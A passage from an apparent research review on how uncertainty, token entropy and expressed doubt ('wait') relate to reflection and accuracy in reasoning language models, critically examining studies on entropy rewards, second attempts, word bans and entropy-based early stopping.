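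Training with this reward cut DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average response on four benchmarks from 8,474 to 2,746 tokens and raised its accuracy from 58.1% to 68.0%. Part of the accuracy gain may come from finishing within the test's limit of 16,384 tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, the original model averaged more than 11,000 tokens and scored 24.2%, about the level of guessing among four options.

Comparing ETR with plain entropy minimization gives more direct evidence about reflection. Rewarding low entropy throughout the response gave an average length of about 2,650 tokens, close to ETR's, but far fewer words such as "wait", "check" and "maybe", so shorter responses can't explain the difference. Lowering entropy everywhere evidently also removes the wording of reflection, as one would expect if reflective text has higher entropy than the rest. The model may still check its work in more predictable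 language, which a word count would miss.

Xiong and colleagues also computed the reward from individual tokens instead of steps.

| Version | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.13% | 8,474 |
| ETR by step | 68.04% | 2,746 |
| ETR by token | 56.31% | 1,536 |

They argue that a single token isn't a meaningful unit of reasoning, so changes in its entropy mostly reflect word choice rather than uncertainty about the logic. Training on this noise compresses the response too much and removes steps the model needs. Their argument fits the evidence that token entropy often has little to do with uncertainty about the answer.

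However, switching from steps to tokens also changes how much text the reward covers. If the fading factor stays at 0.9, the last 22 tokens carry the weight that the last 22 steps did, and the first token counts about as much as all the later ones together. The poor result could come from rewarding a predictable final sentence rather than from lexical noise. Adjusting the factor so that both versions cover the same amount of text would distinguish between these explanations.

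### Following reflection and confidence through training

Reinforcement learning appears to strengthen backtracking when it is needed. *BODHI* (2026) placed models in 2,500 dead ends, from which they could reach the goal only by reversing their last move. The average probability of reversing was 0.065 in a distilled version of SmolLM3-3B and 0.169 in a version trained by reinforcement learning. The corresponding probabilities for Qwen3-8B were 0.007 and 0.154. The researchers had asked whether the loss of diversity in this kind of training would reduce backtracking, and found the opposite.

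*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a possible reason, based on a simplified setting in which a model searches for a path through a graph. Demonstrations of the shortest path contain no wrong turns, so a model trained on them may never learn to go back. In reinforcement learning, the model takes its own wrong turns and can learn from the attempts in which it recovers. This account requires the model to detect a dead end but not to be uncertain, since it can have high confidence that a path has failed.

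If training mainly connects existing signals to new behaviour, the signals should change little. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested this for arithmetic errors on 13 checkpoints from OLMo-2-1B's reinforcement learning. They planted mistakes in solutions to GSM8K problems and trained probes to detect them. For the main type of error, the probes' AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint, while the model's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

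A probe could tell early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer (AUROC up to 0.93) but was near chance at intermediate steps. This suggests that training changed how the model produces its answer more than how it represents errors. But the gain in accuracy was small, and a larger change in behaviour might have required a change in the error signal too. Bangera and Gupta also didn't measure confidence or reflection, so their results show only that an error signal can stay stable while performance improves.

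Stephen Cheng and colleagues suggest following the confidence direction in the same way, because latent confidence was related to stopping in their two models trained by reinforcement learning but not in the distilled one. Those models differ in many other ways, so checkpoints from a single training run would give a cleaner comparison. Running every checkpoint over the same fixed traces would also keep changes in writing style from affecting the measurement. If confidence became a better predictor of the next backtracking word while the direction stayed much the same, that would be good evidence that training connects an existing confidence signal to reflection.

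## When does reflecting under uncertainty improve the answer?

Reflection improves an answer when the answer is wrong and the model can find the error, but it can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Most checks after a first answer leave it unchanged, though some correct errors. High token entropy helps identify attempts that are probably wrong and therefore worth repeating. There is much less evidence that expressing doubt makes the repeated attempt succeed.

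### Checks after the first answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the largest count of what reflections achieve. The team collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line that gave a candidate answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of the answers it found in a sample of 100 traces. Kang and colleagues define a reflection as the text between two successive candidate answers, so their count excludes any doubt or backtracking before the first answer.

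More than 90% of these reflections ended with the same answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because models repeatedly return to answers that are already right, and those reflections can't correct anything. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right at its first attempt, and reflects on each answer five times. If it corrects 4 of the 20 wrong answers, only 4 of its 500 reflections (0.8%) correct an answer, but they remove a fifth of its errors.

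Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to end Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one. Stopping there shortened responses by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, so continuing past the first answer removed about a fifth of the errors. On MATH-500, where accuracy was 94.4% with early stopping and 97.4% without it, continuing removed more than half of the errors. Yan and colleagues likewise found that suppressing reflection reduced the number of correct answers most on easy questions. Kang and colleagues' detector may sometimes have stopped the model before it had a real answer, which would exaggerate the benefit of continuing.

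Kang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether a later reflection would correct an error. If the classifier predicted a correction, the model could continue to its third candidate answer. Accuracy rose to 81.8%, and the saving in tokens fell to 24.5%.

Kang and colleagues found that models gave fewer candidate answers on harder datasets, and they conclude that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty. But on hard problems much of the doubt may come before the first answer, and their count leaves that out. Yan and colleagues, who counted reflective steps throughout the trace, found more of them on questions the model usually got wrong.

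### Training on traces with more reflections

Reflections in training data can improve a model's first answers. Kang and colleagues took correct traces that reached the right answer more than six times and made six training sets by cutting them after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set, using 28 million tokens each time. Models trained on the longest traces scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for 0.3.

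Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in two other models. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in a 7B model and 4.6 points in a 32B model, while the gain from later reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

Kang and colleagues suggest that traces with more reflections expose a model to more ways of solving the same problem. Better reflection could also improve the first answer, since a model may doubt and correct several steps before proposing one. But in the experiment with shortened traces, the models used about the same number of tokens to reach their first answer whichever version of the traces they trained on, so there is no sign that they reflected more before it.

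Kang and colleagues found that training models on more examples of successful correction did not make them better at correcting themselves. The study varied, from 0% to 100%, the share of training traces in which a reflection fixed a wrong answer. The chance that a trained model would follow a wrong answer with a right one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no upward trend.

### Changes of strategy

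d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro examined a rarer event, a change of strategy partway through a trace. Over their three tasks, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 2.6% of the traces with a change and 16.4% of those without one. This comparison is misleading, because about 83% of the changes came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved. But the gap was also large in mathematics alone, including for bigger models.

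| Model | Accuracy without a change of strategy | Accuracy with one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.3% | 20.4% |

Difficulty explains part of the gap, since models change strategy more often on hard problems. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, comparing traces of the same problem reduced the gap from 18.4 points to 8.3. The remaining gap doesn't prove that changing strategy does harm, because a model often changes strategy when its current one is failing, and those traces would probably have done badly anyway.

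The token limit may also have put these traces at a disadvantage. The mathematics prompt allowed only 750 tokens, so a model that dropped an approach after 500 had 250 left for another. This limit might also explain why DeepSeek-R1 got only about half of the MATH-500 problems right, even though *From Emergence to Control* measured 84% for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters.

If uncertainty made reflection useful, changes of strategy should work better in high-entropy traces than in others. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro split Qwen2.5-1.5B's mathematics traces into the 20% with the highest average entropy and the rest. In both groups, traces with a change of strategy were less accurate than those without one, by 7.4 percentage points in the high-entropy group and 22.9 points in the rest. The gap was smaller in the high-entropy group partly because only about 20% of those traces were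 correct, which left less room for accuracy to fall.

Among high-entropy traces of the same problem, changing strategy had no clear effect in either direction (p = 0.74). The result is therefore only weak evidence that changing strategy hurts an uncertain model, and no evidence that it helps.

### A forced second attempt

Making the model try again worked better. After each response, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro reran the query with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider" and told the model to think step by step. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% on MATH-500, but by only 0.5 points on crosswords and close to zero on Rush Hour.

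The paper's counts also show how often the second attempt corrected a wrong answer and how often it lost a right one.

| Model | Accuracy, first attempt | Accuracy, second attempt | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The smallest model abandoned right answers as readily as wrong ones. Its accuracy rose because it had about twice as many wrong answers to begin with. In general, if a is the accuracy of the first attempt, c the share of wrong answers corrected and l the share of right answers lost, then

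change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − al

A second attempt therefore helps on average if a is below c / (c + l). This break-even point is about 51% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 67% for Qwen2.5-7B and 37% for Llama. Llama's first attempts were right 44% of the time, so making it reconsider lowered its score.

The formula may also explain why a second attempt helps more when entropy is high. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it raised accuracy by 15.4 points in the fifth of cases where the first attempt had the highest entropy, and by 5.8 points in the rest. First-attempt accuracy was 19.7% in the high-entropy group and 35.9% in the other. If the model corrected 23% of wrong answers and lost 23% of right ones in both groups, the formula would predict gains of about 14 and 7 points, close to the observed gains. High entropy may therefore indicate that the first answer is more likely to be wrong, but not that the model is better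 at correcting it.

A regression in the paper fits this explanation. Once the analysis accounted for the problem and whether the first attempt was right, higher entropy had no clear effect on the accuracy of the second attempt in mathematics (odds ratio 1.02, p = 0.15). A smaller experiment with three other instructions did find an effect (odds ratios 2.2 to 2.5), but it used only one checkpoint and one temperature, so the larger analysis deserves more weight.

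### The second attempt or the doubt?

Sampling another answer can't alone explain the gain, because a fresh sample from the same prompt has the same accuracy on average. But besides expressing doubt, the instruction told the model to reason step by step, which can help on its own. If the model could see its first attempt, it also had more text to work with and another 750 tokens to finish.

A comparison with a neutral instruction, such as "Please continue", would help to separate these effects, but d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared the second attempt only with the first. Chang and colleagues included a neutral control and found that reflective words such as "Wait" led to higher accuracy than the control, so the wording can matter. But every solution in that experiment was wrong before the words were added, so the experiment did not test whether the same words do harm after a correct solution.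 The results for Llama suggest that they could.

### The theory that doubt must be written down

Kim and colleagues argue that a model's uncertainty helps its reasoning only once the model puts it into words. They call this "epistemic verbalization" and distinguish it from procedural steps such as calculations. They assume that once a model has taken a wrong path, further procedural steps provide too little information to settle the answer. A remark such as "Is that step correct?" could then help by adding the model's doubt to the text it uses to generate its next words.

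The theory includes a limit on how long this takes. Let H₀ be the answer entropy at the start and ε the level at which the answer counts as settled. Suppose that, while entropy is above ε, each step has a probability of at least p of lowering it by at least δ through a statement of doubt. The expected number of steps τ until the answer is settled then satisfies

E[τ] ≤ (H₀ − ε) / (pδ)

If four answers are equally likely, H₀ is ln 4 ≈ 1.386 nats. With ε = 0.1, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.3, entropy has to fall by 1.286 nats, and each step lowers it by at least 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 nats on average. The limit is therefore 1.286 / 0.015, or about 86 steps. If useful statements of doubt are one-fifth as common (p = 0.01), the limit rises to about 429 steps.

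The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that entropy keeps falling at this minimum rate. It would hold for any kind of step that met this condition, including ordinary algebra. The mathematics does not show that statements of doubt, rather than calculations, meet it.

The proof also requires that the remaining steps not raise entropy on average, a condition missing from the proposition. If entropy falls by 0.3 nats at 5% of steps and rises by 0.016 nats at the other 95%, it doesn't fall on average, and the limit no longer holds. Even when the answer entropy is low, the answer may be wrong. Kim and colleagues treat low entropy as necessary for success but not sufficient.

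Unspoken uncertainty may also have considerable influence, because a model can attend to its own earlier activations as well as to the words at those positions. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B stored information about its confidence at a newline, which expressed no doubt, and later used that information when rating its answer.

The formal argument also has a problem. The model computes its assessment from the text so far, so the assessment adds no information about the answer for someone who knows the text and the model. Writing the assessment down can therefore help only by making it easier to use or by giving the model more tokens in which to compute.

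The paper's evidence that statements of doubt are informative is limited. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-8B-Base continued with a wrong approach, while a version trained on long traces wrote remarks such as "Wait, let me check" and recovered. HSIC, which the paper uses to measure how much information the activations carry about the correct answer, stayed higher in the trained version. It was high in passages where the model evaluated its reasoning, but not at every word such as "Alternatively". This fits the theory, but the two models differ in much more than whether they express doubt.

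### Removing or adding statements of doubt

Kim and colleagues also tested the theory by blocking 13 words associated with uncertainty, including "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "check". Performance fell by 25% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 19% in the 14B version. They report that the models still expressed doubt in other ways, but their example contains "correct" and "check", which are both on the list, so the block may have been incomplete.

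Adding "Wait" just before Qwen3-14B-Base gave its final answer did not help. In the published example, the model repeated its calculation and got the same wrong number. Including two examples of hesitant reasoning in the prompt improved performance substantially, but those examples also showed the model how to explore a problem at length, so the improvement may not come from the hesitation.

The training experiment produced the largest differences. Kim and colleagues trained models on 800 long traces that contained many expressions of doubt, including an average of 77 "wait"s per trace. They then had a 32B reasoning model, or the model in training, rewrite the traces as confident solutions. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, where one problem is worth 3.3 points.

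| Model | Before training | Original traces | Rewritten by the model itself | Rewritten by the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.7% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 80.0% | 73.3% | 23.3% | – |

Training on confident traces gave much worse results for three of the four models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed the opposite result. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the very low probability the model gave words such as "Wait" before training. It may have been unable to learn a style that uses such words from so few examples.

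The 32B model was instructed to leave out "wandering or trial-and-error", so its rewriting probably removed failed approaches and many checks along with the expressions of doubt. The model had also already seen the original solution when it wrote each new version. A student trained on such text might learn to write down the right step without learning how to find it. A fairer test of the theory would delete only the hesitant phrases and keep the failed approaches and checks.

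The drop for the 32B model is also probably smaller than it looks. Kim and colleagues report the untrained model's best score, which came from sampling at a temperature of 0.7. At temperature 0, which they used for the models trained on the original traces, the untrained model scored 50.0%. If they also used temperature 0 for the models trained on rewritten traces, the fair comparison is between 50.0% and 23.3%, and the original traces raised accuracy rather than lowering it.

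Kang and colleagues shortened traces by removing only the checks after the first answer, keeping all the exploration before it. Training on the shortened traces gave scores about 4 points lower than training on the longest version, a much smaller gap than most of those in the table. The models and tests differ, but the contrast suggests that exploration before the first answer matters more for training than repeated checks after it.

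### Banning "wait"

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested a similar ban in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* and got quite different results. Their method, NoWait, makes it almost impossible for a model to write "wait", "hmm", "but", "maybe", "check" and about a dozen other words. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, then the change in tokens.

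| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | +4.3, −30% | −2.0, −16% | +1.3, −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | +6.0, −28% | −0.7, −26% | +3.3, −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.8, −13% | +2.0, −16% | −2.2, −14% |

The changes on AIME are small enough to be chance, since each test has only 30 problems. Unfinished traces counted as wrong, so accuracy may have risen in some cases because more traces finished within the 32,768-token limit. The ban did more damage on some visual tasks. Kimi-VL, a model that reasons about images, used 60% fewer tokens on EMMA-mini but lost 7.3 points of accuracy.

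The models in the table were all trained with reinforcement learning. Distilled Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang, Feng and colleagues suggest that distilled models depend more on the structure of the traces they learned from. These models are also smaller, but size can't fully explain the drop, because Kim and colleagues saw a large drop in a distilled model with 32 billion parameters. The type of training may therefore explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

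The effect of banning "wait" also depends on where the ban applies. Liu, Shen and colleagues blocked the word only where its probability was below a threshold, and their 1.5B distilled model lost little accuracy. A complete ban also blocks "Wait" where it is nearly certain. If "Wait" has a probability of 0.95 and "So" has 0.03, the ban raises "So" to 0.6, and the model has to continue from text it would rarely have generated. Some of the accuracy loss in distilled models could come from these forced continuations rather than from the absence of expressed doubt.

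With NoWait, Qwen3-32B still reflected on one AMC problem. It rejected a false solution and checked its answer against both original equations, but it no longer derived the same result five times. NoWait therefore does not show that models can do without reflection. It supports Kim and colleagues' view that the particular words are not essential, but leaves open whether doubt in some other form is necessary.

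### Stopping when entropy is low

If low entropy means that an answer is probably right, a model could stop early on those questions and reflect only on the others. Sharma and Chopra (2025) tested this in *Think Just Enough* by letting a model refine its answer over up to four steps of up to 8,192 tokens each. The model stopped after the first step if that step's average token entropy was no higher than the average for correct answers. For Qwen3-30B on AIME 2024, average entropy was 0.24 bits for correct first answers and 0.45 bits for wrong ones.

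| Model and test | Accuracy after one step | Accuracy after four steps | Reported token saving | Accuracy on stopped questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, AIME 2025 | 77% | 90.0% | 26.7% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, GPQA-Diamond | 62% | 65.2% | 38% | 94% |
| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2024 | 70% | 73.3% | 43.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, GPQA-Diamond | 57% | 70.7% | 50.5% | 92% |

Sharma and Chopra report savings of 26.7% to 50.5% across nine combinations of model and test, with no loss of accuracy. But the accuracy in the last column is based on the answers after all four steps, even for questions where the model would have stopped earlier, so it can't reveal a loss from stopping. In a separate analysis of first-step answers by GPT-OSS 20B on GPQA-Diamond, only about 80% of the answers below the threshold were right.

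The reported savings appear to be the share of questions stopped early, not the share of tokens saved. Each AIME savings figure matches a whole number of questions out of 30, and the accuracies are consistent with those counts. For example, savings of 26.7% correspond to 8 of 30 questions, and an accuracy of 88% corresponds to 7 of those 8. A stopped question still uses the first of its four steps, so if the steps are equally long, the true token savings are three-quarters of the reported figures, or 20% to 38%.

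The threshold also has to be set separately for each model and test, using questions with known answers. In Llama 3.3 70B, entropy was almost the same for correct and incorrect answers. Sharma and Chopra attribute this to the model not having had the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models, but one model is weak evidence for that explanation. Zhu and colleagues found that average entropy was somewhat informative in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which, like Llama, was not trained on long reasoning traces.

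Sharma and Chopra propose using the computation saved by stopping early on some questions for the uncertain ones. If there are 100 model calls for 50 questions and 30 questions stop after one call, the other 20 can have 3.5 calls each on average. Whether this helps depends on how often the extra calls correct a wrong answer and how often they change a right answer to a wrong one. Entropy after the first step helps predict whether the current answer is right, but as Sharma and Chopra acknowledge, it doesn't show whether more reasoning could fix a wrong one. Running all four steps on every question and comparing the first and last answers at each level of entropy would directly measure how often each kind of change happens.
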